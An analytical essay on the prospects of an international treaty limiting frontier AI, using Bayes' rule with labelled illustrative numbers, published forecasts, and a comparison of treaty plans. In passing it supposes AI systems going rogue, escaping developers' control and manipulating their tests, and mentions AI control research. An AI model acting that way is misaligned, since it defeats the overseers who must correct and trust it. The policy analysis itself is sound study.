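Earlier negotiations don't give reliable odds of a treaty on frontier AI, because there are too few of them and people remember the successes better than the failures. An estimate therefore has to start from a judgement about how likely governments are to agree. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, then helps in deciding how much the summits should change that judgement.

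### Bayes' rule in plain words

The rule is a method for choosing between explanations when new evidence arrives. Each explanation starts with a weight, the probability it seemed to have before the evidence, and the weights add up to 1. For each explanation, we ask how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true, and multiply the weight by the answer. We then divide each result by the total, so that the weights add up to 1 again:

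new weight = (old weight × probability of the evidence under that view) ÷ (sum of these products for all the views)

The summit retreat should change the relative weight of two explanations only by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the retreat under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If the retreat was twice as probable under the unwillingness view as under the administration view, the ratio is 2, and the weight of the unwillingness view relative to the administration view doubles. Evidence that is equally probable under every view should not change their weights, however much it shocked people at the time.

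### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. They are round figures that show how the arithmetic works, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose someone gives the three views equal weight and puts the chance of a binding limit by 2035 at 2% if the unwillingness view is right, 15% if the venue view is right and 10% if the administration view is right. Their overall estimate is the average, 9.0%.

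The next piece of evidence is the retreat at Paris and New Delhi. Under the unwillingness view, its illustrative probability is 0.8, because governments that dislike limits would probably let the subject drop. Under the venue view it is 0.6, because a host that is free to change the subject often will, but not always. Under the administration view it is 0.4, because France moved away from frontier risk before the American election, and this view gives no reason to expect that.

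Multiplying each weight of one third by these figures gives 0.27, 0.20 and 0.13, which add up to 0.60. Dividing by that total gives new weights of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. The estimate is now 0.44 × 2% + 0.33 × 15% + 0.22 × 10%, or 8.1%, so taking the whole retreat into account lowers the estimate by less than one percentage point.

The next piece of evidence is the channel for talks on AI that the US and China opened in 2026. Suppose the probability of this happening was 0.5 under the venue view, which expects more from direct talks than from summits, and 0.2 under each of the other views. The venue view then has more than half the weight, and the estimated chance of a treaty rises to 10.4%, which is higher than before the summits' retreat.

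| Illustrative step | Weight of unwillingness view | Weight of venue view | Weight of administration view | Chance of a binding limit by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 9.0% |
| After the retreat | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 8.1% |
| After the US–China channel | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 10.4% |
| Sceptical variant: the channel is equally likely under all views | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 8.1% |
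| Sceptical variant: the retreat has probability 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, with no channel | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6.2% |

(Some rows do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

A sceptic has good reason to reject the rise from 8.1% to 10.4%. Defenders of the unwillingness view can say that they expected hotlines and exchanges without a cap, so 0.2 is too low a probability for the channel under their view. If the channel was equally likely under all three views, the estimate stays at 8.1%. If its probability was 0.5 under both the unwillingness and venue views, and 0.2 only under the administration view, the estimate would fall to 7.8%.

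A sceptic might also think the retreat was stronger evidence than the example assumes. The second variant gives the retreat a probability of 0.9 under the unwillingness view and 0.3 under the other two, a likelihood ratio of 3. Updating on the retreat alone then lowers the estimated chance of a treaty to 6.2%, almost a third below the starting figure. This reading of the summits is harsh because it assumes that, if governments were not generally unwilling, frontier risk would have had a 70% chance of staying on the agenda, even with hosts who wanted to talk about growth.

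### What the example hides

The simple form of Bayes' rule used here assumes that exactly one of the three views is true, but they can all be true together. France had its own reasons for changing the subject, the summit format let it do so, and the US refusal was probably why Britain didn't sign the Paris statement. A fuller calculation would include combinations of the views, each with its own chance of a treaty. If governments are reluctant and the forum was also weak, a better forum would remove only one of the two obstacles, so the chance of a treaty would probably be nearer to 2% than to 15%. Leaving out these combinations therefore makes the estimated chance of a treaty slightly too high.

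The example counts Paris and New Delhi as one observation because the two summits are not independent. India inherited a series that France had already turned towards investment, co-chaired the Paris meeting, and faced the same US administration. Once Paris had dropped frontier risk, we would expect New Delhi to do much the same under all three views, so the second summit adds little evidence. Applying the figures 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 twice, once for each summit, would count much of the same evidence twice and give an estimate of 7.1%.

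The estimated chance of a treaty depends most on the chance we assume under each view, and the summits provide almost no evidence about those assumptions. Suppose an optimist doubles two of the illustrative figures, to 30% under the venue view and 20% under the administration view. Their estimate falls from 17.3% before the retreat to 15.3% after it. A pessimist who lowers the same two figures to 4% and 3% goes from 3.0% to 2.9%. The retreat changes neither estimate by more than about two percentage points, and the two still differ by more than 12 points afterward.

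The assumptions also limit how far any evidence can move the estimate. With the original figures, it must stay between 2% and 15%, because it is a weighted average of those two figures and 10%. Someone who thinks the retreat makes a treaty almost impossible must already have assumed that a treaty was almost impossible under the unwillingness view, an assumption the summits did not show to be true.

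### Published forecasts of a treaty

Forecasters have published several estimates, although most concern something weaker than a binding limit. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has the longest record. In Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which opened on 12 March, users estimate the chance that both countries will be party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In a nearly identical question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, users estimate the chance that the two countries will have signed one. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of questions, includes later forecasts for both questions.

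| What the US and China would have to do | Date of forecast | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" | January 2025 | 35% | 59% |
| Sign such a treaty | October 2025 | 26% | 40% |
| Be party to such a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% |
| Be party to such a treaty | October 2025 | 16% | 25% |

These figures are much higher than the 8.1% in the example, mainly because the word "monitors" covers a treaty that only requires governments to report large training runs. In October 2025, the figures for 2035 also differed by 15 points depending on whether the question said "signed" or "party to." Part of that gap makes sense, since the US often signs treaties that it never ratifies. But part of it may be noise, because only 26 people had answered the question about signing by then, and only 22 had answered the other.

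The forecast for signing by 2035 fell by 19 points between January and October 2025, a period that includes the Paris summit. The fall is a poor measure of the summit's effect, because Donald Trump also took office that January, and with 19 forecasters at the start and 26 at the end, a few newcomers could have moved the result on their own.

A newer Metaculus question, "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?", is closer to a real limit. In June 2026, a larger group of 144 forecasters gave it a 9% chance. They answered before Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI. An "agreement" might include an informal deal that creates no legal duty. Even so, 9% before 2029 suggests these forecasters are more hopeful than the person in the example, who gives a binding limit about the same chance but allows six more years.

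The forecasting question closest to a binding limit is a market on Manifold, a prediction site. According to a copy on Mantic in March 2026, traders put the chance of an enforced international moratorium on the most advanced AI by the end of 2033 at 23%. The restriction had to be "binding or enforced, not merely advisory", and a strict limit on computing power could qualify. Coordinated national policies would also count, so the moratorium would not require a treaty. Very few people had traded, and the figure may reflect the opinions of one or two of them.

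Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and the Next Global Order* asked foreign policy experts how likely it was that a multilateral treaty would be in force by 2035 with "legally binding obligations on signatories regarding the development or deployment of frontier AI systems". The treaty also had to include verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting". This wording is better than that of any of the Metaculus questions, although a treaty that only regulated how companies deploy their models would also count. Respondents answered on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so their answers do not translate into a probability.

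Experts surveyed for Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* were pessimistic on a related question, how coherent AI governance is likely to be in 2035. More than 80% rated it below 50 out of 100, and the median score was 29. A plurality thought a US-China agreement was the most likely route to a binding multilateral one. The survey drew on members of CFR and its partner institutes, and 84% of those who gave their location were in North America, so it is weak evidence of what experts in Beijing expect.

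Professional AI forecasters consider national restrictions much more likely than a treaty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions) both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, two days before Washington barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. That order did not count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

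None of these forecasts is good enough to replace the assumptions in the example. The better ones are vaguely worded or give no percentages, and the precise ones come from very few forecasters. But they suggest that 2% to 15% is not an absurdly pessimistic range for a binding limit, since in October 2025 forecasters put the chance of a much looser treaty by 2035 at 25%.

### Four tests and what each view predicts

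Forecasts are more useful if people say in advance which events should change their minds. Four events could help show which of the three views is right, though two have no fixed date.

| Test | Date | Unwillingness view | Venue view | Administration view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva AI summit | 21–22 June 2027 | General words about frontier risk at most | Little change, unless Switzerland makes frontier risk a priority | The US resists any text that points towards international rules |
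| Written US–China text | No date set; a fair deadline is the end of 2027 | Covers incidents, testing or military use, but not training | Moves from exchanging views to some restraint on development | Deals that suit the US, without rules from a world body |
| New US president | 20 January 2029 | Friendlier language but no cap | No change until the talks move to a better forum | The US resumes work on risk thresholds, and others follow |
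| Serious AI incident | Unknown | National measures, or a narrow treaty on that one danger | A stronger response where a working channel already exists | The response depends on who is president |

### Geneva, June 2027

Early reports gave the theme of the Geneva summit as the international law of AI. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, had said hosting would let it highlight international law and fundamental rights and strengthen Switzerland as a centre of research and innovation. The official theme is now "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for everyone and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

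Safety is back in the programme, but the focus is on how people use AI rather than how companies train it. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, has also stressed that everyone, including developing countries, should be able to take part in AI, and that its governance must work in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The threats he named in July 2026 were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a set of outside proposals, similarly proposes practical governance and tools that would still be useful after the summit.

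Some of the plans should please critics of the Paris and New Delhi summits. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political outcome, and the main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The delegate in charge is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory, from 2016 to 2025 and knows how governments cooperate on expensive science. BAKOM says the framework is open enough to respond to developments in AI. Switzerland could still add frontier risk to the agenda before June, perhaps through the preparatory events it calls the Road to Geneva.

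Given the present agenda, a weak text is likely under all three views, so it should change the estimate little. In the illustrative example, the estimate now stands at 8.1%. Suppose that a declaration with no commitment on frontier risk has a probability of 0.95 under the unwillingness view, 0.85 under the venue view and 0.9 under the administration view. Such a declaration would lower the estimate only to 7.8%. A text that revived the Seoul thresholds, with a date and someone responsible for them, would have the remaining probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.1, and would raise the estimate to 10.8%. Treating another bland declaration as new proof that a treaty is impossible would count the Paris evidence again.

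The 2028 summit may be a better test of whether the host determines what a summit discusses. The United Arab Emirates will host it, according to Swissinfo (2026), and the Emirates signed the September 2026 appeal for an institution that would convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. If their own summit ignores thresholds, it will be hard to blame the retreat entirely on hosts with other interests. But the Emirates also want investment in AI, so they may face the same temptation as France and India to focus the summit on that.

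### A written text from Washington and Beijing

The September 2026 texts show that the two governments can agree on wording when they want to. To count in favour of a binding limit, a text would have to go further by naming something that neither country may let its developers do and including some way to check compliance. Both governments would also have to publish it in matching words.

Even a successful dialogue may produce nothing of this kind. Brookings calls the dialogue it recommends "not a negotiation at all", because the two sides would only share their assessments of particular risks and their methods for reducing them. Any mutual understandings they reached might fall short of formal commitments, as the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons did. Another joint statement about human control would therefore be weak evidence that a treaty had become more likely.

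Verification is the most revealing issue to watch, because Chatham House and Leicht both see the secrecy of model weights and training as an obstacle to any enforceable agreement. A text that allowed even limited inspections, such as counting the chips in a data centre, would be much stronger evidence of states' willingness to accept binding limits than anything 90 countries could sign at a summit.

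The end of 2027 is a reasonable deadline because it gives the new channel about 15 months and comes just before the American presidential primaries. If the two governments have agreed only on alerts and testing methods by then, the view that the retreat counts only against summit diplomacy should lose some weight, since the better forum will have had time to work. It should not lose all its weight, because the nuclear powers spent longer than that on much simpler questions.

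### A new American president

The US elects its next president on 7 November 2028. If the winner shares Trump's dislike of international rules, the new presidency will not test the administration view, so the view will be neither refuted nor better supported.

If the winner does not share it, the test over the following year will be whether the US asks to resume work on risk thresholds and whether governments such as France and India go along with it. Both would have to happen to support the administration view, because it holds that Washington changed the direction of the summits as well as its own decision on whether to sign.

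Even a clear success might barely raise the chance of a treaty. If the US returned to the voluntary promises made at Seoul but went no further, as under Biden, the administration view should get more weight. But the 10% chance of a binding limit that the example assumes under that view should fall, which could cancel out the effect of the added weight.

### A serious incident

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens by then, is as likely as not to happen by 2035, which implies roughly a one in three chance by 2035. Respondents most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

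In the CFR survey, more than 70% of respondents thought a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent, and only 9% expected it to have little effect. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, call an accident "the most likely trigger for change". That overstates the result, because respondents rated each event separately and did not have to choose between them. More coherent governance could also mean shared reporting rules or common technical standards, without limiting anyone's training.

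Smaller incidents have already had some effect. In September, the Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that recent cases of AI systems going rogue had made US-China talks on loss of control more urgent, and that there were signs of an opening for them. The two governments agreed on an incident channel later that month. The reaction to a much worse event should be easier to interpret if people decide beforehand what would count as evidence. A ban on one misuse, such as building pathogens, would fit Leicht's expectation of narrow agreements after a crisis. A cap on training would be strong evidence against the general unwillingness view.

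The kind of incident will matter as much as its size. If criminals use a model to shut down a power grid, governments will probably want to control who has access to such models, and the US and China could agree on that while both keep building them. If a model escapes its developer's control and shuts down the grid on its own, restricting access would not solve the problem, and limiting development would be a more natural response.

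An incident also differs from the other tests because it could change what governments want. A treaty signed six months after a disaster would not show that governments had been willing to sign one in 2025, when they let the thresholds lapse in Paris. The unwillingness view could therefore be right about the summits and still be a poor guide to what the same governments would do after an incident.

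## How plans that rely on a treaty should change under each view

Some plans for reaching superintelligence safely fail, or lose most of their value, without a binding international agreement. The retreat of the summits matters much more to some of these plans than to others, because the plans need different things from different governments.

### What the plans need from governments

The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The cap is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI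 Act presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the cap allows. Because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of computing power, the agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The halt might last for decades, though people could keep using existing models.

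The United States and China would have to be the first to join the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). They would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run. Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking chips, which are easier to find than software. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move the hardware into a monitored facility. Either government could ask for an inspection at short notice. The two would press other countries to join, and if sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could use force against a site where somebody was building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the US would give up its lead in AI under their agreement. Losing that lead is Leicht's main reason for doubting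 that the US would accept even a short pause.

The draft has no date, but Scher and colleagues want the halt in place before AI can automate AI research. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations now would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and the draft does not require anyone to monitor runs below that size. Governments that signed in 2031 would therefore have to set much lower limits and inspect far more computers.

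ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, set out its plan in *A Narrow Path*. Governments would first stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, through national laws, licences for advanced AI and a treaty. They would then build international institutions strong enough to keep the ban from collapsing, and only then develop powerful AI that people can control. In ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, national laws come first and help create pressure for a treaty.

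ControlAI's plan could in theory work without China. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) allows for a ban that China does not join, as long as the countries behind it can deter everyone outside it. This would be hard because a coalition able to stop Chinese companies from training large models would need stronger measures than the present export controls and would almost certainly have to include the US. There is also little time. Miotti (2026) warns in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that within a few years superintelligence might take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible.

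The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, prefers a slowdown to a halt. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes how the US and China could delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how it would work. The two governments would locate existing chips, move them to data centres that the other side can audit, and raise a shared ceiling on capabilities step by step. In the mid-2030s, they would pause once AI is about as good as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

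The plan allows for the possibility that such a deal will end. Earlier arms control agreements broke down, and Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a government could hide about 1.5% of its chips and use them to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than ten years. To discourage either side from leaving early, each could destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal began. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes doing this with kill switches, or by putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. In the scenario, the US president has to choose this course in 2028 or 2029.

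Belfield's plan requires much less. His International AI Agency would promote frontier AI as well as inspect it, and countries without approved regulation could not import the most advanced chips. The US and its allies could begin alone and make agreements with their adversaries later. The third of his five phases for creating the agency is to develop safeguards through the AI summits. There, governments would share evidence, announce policies and align their domestic rules, starting with the risk thresholds ministers had discussed at Seoul. He also suggested a permanent secretariat, five months before the Oxford memo did.

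| Plan | Does it need the AI summits? | Whose consent does it need? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | No | The US and China from the start, then nearly everyone | Before AI can automate AI research |
| ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* | No | The US in practice; China unless others can deter it | Within a few years |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | No | The US and China from the start | A decision in 2028 or 2029 |
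| Belfield's four institutions | Yes, for one phase of the agency | The US and its allies first, China later | No date; "years or decades" |

Only Belfield's plan included a role for the summits, so only his was directly set back at Paris and New Delhi. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order probably set it back more, because the agency in the plan was supposed to grow out of domestic rules like the ones in that order. The retreat matters to the other three plans only as evidence of what Washington and Beijing will accept.

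### Two uses of a year's work

Suppose an organisation is deciding whether to spend a year working towards a treaty or on something that reduces the danger without one. All the numbers here are illustrative. As assumed earlier, the chance of a treaty by 2035 is 2% under the unwillingness view, 15% under the venue view and 10% under the administration view.

Assume that a treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that a year's work on a treaty raises the chance of getting one by a tenth. Under the venue view, that work would raise the chance from 15% to 16.5% and so cut the risk by 0.15 points (1.5% of 10 points). Assume also that the alternative work cuts the risk by 0.05 points under every view.

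| View | Chance of a treaty | Added by a year's work | Risk removed | Better use of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | 2% | 0.2 points | 0.02 points | The alternative |
| Venue | 15% | 1.5 points | 0.15 points | The treaty |
| Administration, if the policy changes before dangerous systems arrive | 10% | 1.0 point | 0.10 points | The treaty |
| Administration, if dangerous systems arrive first | 2% | 0.2 points | 0.02 points | The alternative |

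The 2% in the last row is another round figure, for the small chance that this administration changes its mind in time.

The two uses of the year are equally good when the chance of a treaty is 5%. People who do not know which view is right can use their overall estimate, which was 8.1% after the retreat in the earlier example. At that estimate, treaty work removes about 0.08 points of risk and is still the better choice. The other use would become better only if the weight on the unwillingness view rose from 44% to about 73%, with the weights on the other two views staying in the same proportion to each other. That would take new evidence more than three times as probable under the unwillingness view as under the others. The summit retreat in the example was at most twice as probable under the unwillingness view as under the others.

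When dangerous systems arrive can matter more than any of this. A treaty signed in 2033 would not help against a system built in 2029. Suppose an early arrival halves the chance of a timely treaty under the venue view, to 7.5%, and lowers it to 2% under the administration view. The overall chance is then 3.8%, and the alternative is the better plan. So someone who expects superintelligence very soon could be right to give up on a treaty, even if they think the summits were only a bad forum.

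The result also depends heavily on the assumption that work raises the chance by a tenth of its level, which makes effort least useful where governments are most reluctant. If a year's work added the same amount under every view, this choice would not depend on which view was right.

The first year of work on a treaty may also achieve more than the fiftieth. Miotti and colleagues estimate, mostly from gut feeling by their own account, that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of securing a ban with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. If these estimates are right, each dollar beyond the first $50 million adds, on average, less than a quarter as much to the chance of a ban as the dollars before it. Because returns fall this way, the people working on AI risk as a group should probably do some of both, even if a treaty is the better choice for the next person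 who joins them.

### If governments will not accept limits

Under the unwillingness view, plans should put more effort into measures that one country can take alone. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too.

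Scher and colleagues are less hopeful. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American pause began. Both claims could be true, because a company can reach the frontier quickly by copying others and then slow down when it has nobody left to copy. The value of an American law without a treaty depends on how much the Chinese company would slow down, which is very hard to know in advance.

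American politicians have begun to propose such laws. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Kokotajlo's list of smaller steps includes a rule requiring AI companies to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. Either measure would need a majority in Congress but not a foreign government's consent.

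Another alternative is technical research such as AI control, which means getting useful work out of AI systems that may not be trustworthy by isolating and monitoring them. This work would still be useful if governments signed a treaty, because *AI 2040: Plan A* depends on the same techniques. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could control the first human-level systems, or that such systems could solve alignment quickly. They may be right, but if governments will not sign a treaty, that would make the outlook worse without making a treaty any more likely.

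Under the unwillingness view, a narrow agreement is still possible after a crisis, which is why Leicht wants short proposals ready. MIRI's draft has fifteen articles, and the full report is more than fifty pages long, so leaders at an emergency meeting are unlikely to adopt it whole. They could adopt parts of it, such as its whistleblower protections or short-notice inspections. A shorter text might have a better chance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional treaty in which oversight begins only above a set level of computing power.

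Verification equipment takes longer to prepare than a treaty text. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres is one to two years from being ready. If leaders agreed on inspections the week after a disaster and nobody had built the equipment, they would have to trust each other for that long. The cost is low by the industry's standards. Kokotajlo's group expects the first hardware to cost less than $10 billion and verification to add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. Engineers can start work before any government wants a treaty, and the equipment would also help the US enforce its export controls.

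ControlAI has a different answer to the unwillingness view. It could accept that governments did not want limits in 2025 and still expect to change their minds, because it thinks most politicians have never heard the case. Miotti and colleagues report more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, and say that about half of the British ones they briefed went on to support their campaign. This is a real achievement for a team of fewer than 15 people. However, the statement that British lawmakers signed asks the UK to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, not to support an international ban, and a member of parliament gives up nothing by signing it. The campaign shows that lawmakers will listen, but it is weak evidence that a government would accept the sacrifices a ban requires.

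### If only the forum was wrong

Under the venue view, the goal can stay the same. MIRI's draft and *AI 2040: Plan A* hardly need revising, since both already begin with negotiations between Washington and Beijing.

MIRI also describes a gradual route to its agreement. The US and China would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking the chips on its own territory. Their officials would then set up secure channels, tell each other what their most powerful systems can do, and give notice of large training runs. The two governments would negotiate limits and jointly test ways of verifying them only after those steps. The channel for AI incidents they agreed on in September 2026 fits this route, but they have not announced the exchange of information or the notice of training runs that would make it useful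 for a limit. Anyone who holds the venue view should press for those two steps rather than spend much time on the wording of the next summit declaration.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes a proposal that would suit the same channel. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. She thinks the two governments should try to agree only on when to slow down, not on how fast AI may develop. They would draw up a list of warning signs, such as a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work.

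This is close to what ministers promised to work on at Seoul, but it adds the consequence they left out. Governments would not have to do anything until the signs appear, so it should be easier to sign than a cap. But somebody has to decide whether the signs have appeared, and a government that is ahead at that moment will be tempted to say they have not. Wagman accepts that verification would never be perfect and wants only to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that it is not worthwhile. That still requires some inspection of the laboratories where the signs would appear first.

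Belfield's plan needs more repair. He posted the paper in July 2025, but its text dates from September 2024 and still treats the French summit as upcoming. The US–China channel could replace his summit phase as the place for a first agreement on thresholds, because it includes both sides of the bargain. The network of national AI safety institutes is the more obvious replacement, since his plan already gives it the technical work, but China is not a member and would be left out of any thresholds the network set. The institutes could still supply the tests.

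Moving treaty negotiations to a coalition of smaller countries is a more doubtful option. Amadori co-wrote a paper that recommends a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence. These countries could move quickly, as the governments that banned landmines did, but they would need leverage over the great powers that stayed out. The Netherlands, for instance, has the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it would risk its relations with Washington if it used that position against American companies.

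### If one administration is in the way

Under the administration view, a plan's prospects depend on whether it can wait until January 2029. Belfield's plan can wait, because he expected the work to take years or decades. MIRI's draft can wait only if governments then set lower limits than the ones it proposes.

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the hardest case. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, about three weeks before the next president takes office. Waiting for a new president therefore means giving up on about half of the possible futures, by his estimate, because full automation would come first. If both rows for the administration view in the earlier table are equally likely, the average chance of a treaty is 6%, and a year's work on it removes 0.06 points of risk, barely more than the alternative.

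Those who can wait should prepare for the president's first year. They could have a draft text and tested equipment ready by then, and they could start talking to senators now.

Advocates who cannot wait have to persuade this administration. A bilateral agreement with Beijing has the best chance, but only if the administration sees an advantage in it. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would accept the slowdown partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. American officials can use the same reasoning to reject a tie, since the United States is ahead. In the scenario, the president agrees because several alarming incidents have convinced the government that it is losing control of events. One model has already frightened officials into acting, but they responded by restricting who could use it. Advocates would probably have to show the administration that the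 American lead does not protect Americans from their own AI systems.

### When an unlikely plan is still the right one

Supporters of these plans know the odds are poor. *AI 2040: Plan A* put the chance of its plan, or something like it, happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, has since changed his estimate, according to Lawfare, but he told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to people who probably won't listen. MIRI answers that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears.

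A stronger argument for going ahead is that if only a treaty can prevent catastrophe, a low chance of getting one is no reason to work on anything else, because nothing else would help. In the comparison of a year's work, the alternative would then remove no risk instead of 0.05 points, so treaty work would be the better choice even under the unwillingness view.

This argument is valid, but it assumes that the alternatives are worth almost nothing, and its supporters do not quite believe that. Scher and colleagues call preventing superintelligence until the risks are under control "the only acceptable solution". Yet they also say that automating alignment research with AI might work if companies had a proper plan and were much more cautious than they are today, though they consider it an irresponsible gamble. That is a good reason to prefer a treaty if one is available, but if no treaty is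 coming, a gamble that might succeed is worth more than nothing.

Treaty work can still be the better choice under the unwillingness view if a treaty would reduce the risk enough. With a 2% chance and the other assumptions unchanged, the treaty would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 25 percentage points instead of 10. Kokotajlo's figures imply a larger cut. He thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues, and puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% if governments adopt his plan. The difference is at least 35 points, so a year's work would remove at least 0.07 points of risk, more than the alternative would. For someone who puts the total risk at 10%, treaty work could not beat the alternative, because no treaty could remove 25 points. People therefore disagree about treaties partly because they disagree about how dangerous superintelligence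 is, a question no summit could settle.

Even Kokotajlo's case is less secure than it looks. If the danger is that great, the alternatives also have more of it to remove, so they may be worth more than 0.05 points. The work must also raise the chance of a treaty, and even a very well-designed agreement does not do that if the governments concerned have read and rejected it.

The argument also works only for people deciding what to recommend or campaign for. A campaigner can reasonably spend ten years on a 2% chance of a treaty if success would be valuable enough. But if an AI company keeps building more powerful systems because it expects governments to step in before those systems become dangerous, it is relying on the same 2% chance, and it needs a plan for what to do if there is no treaty.
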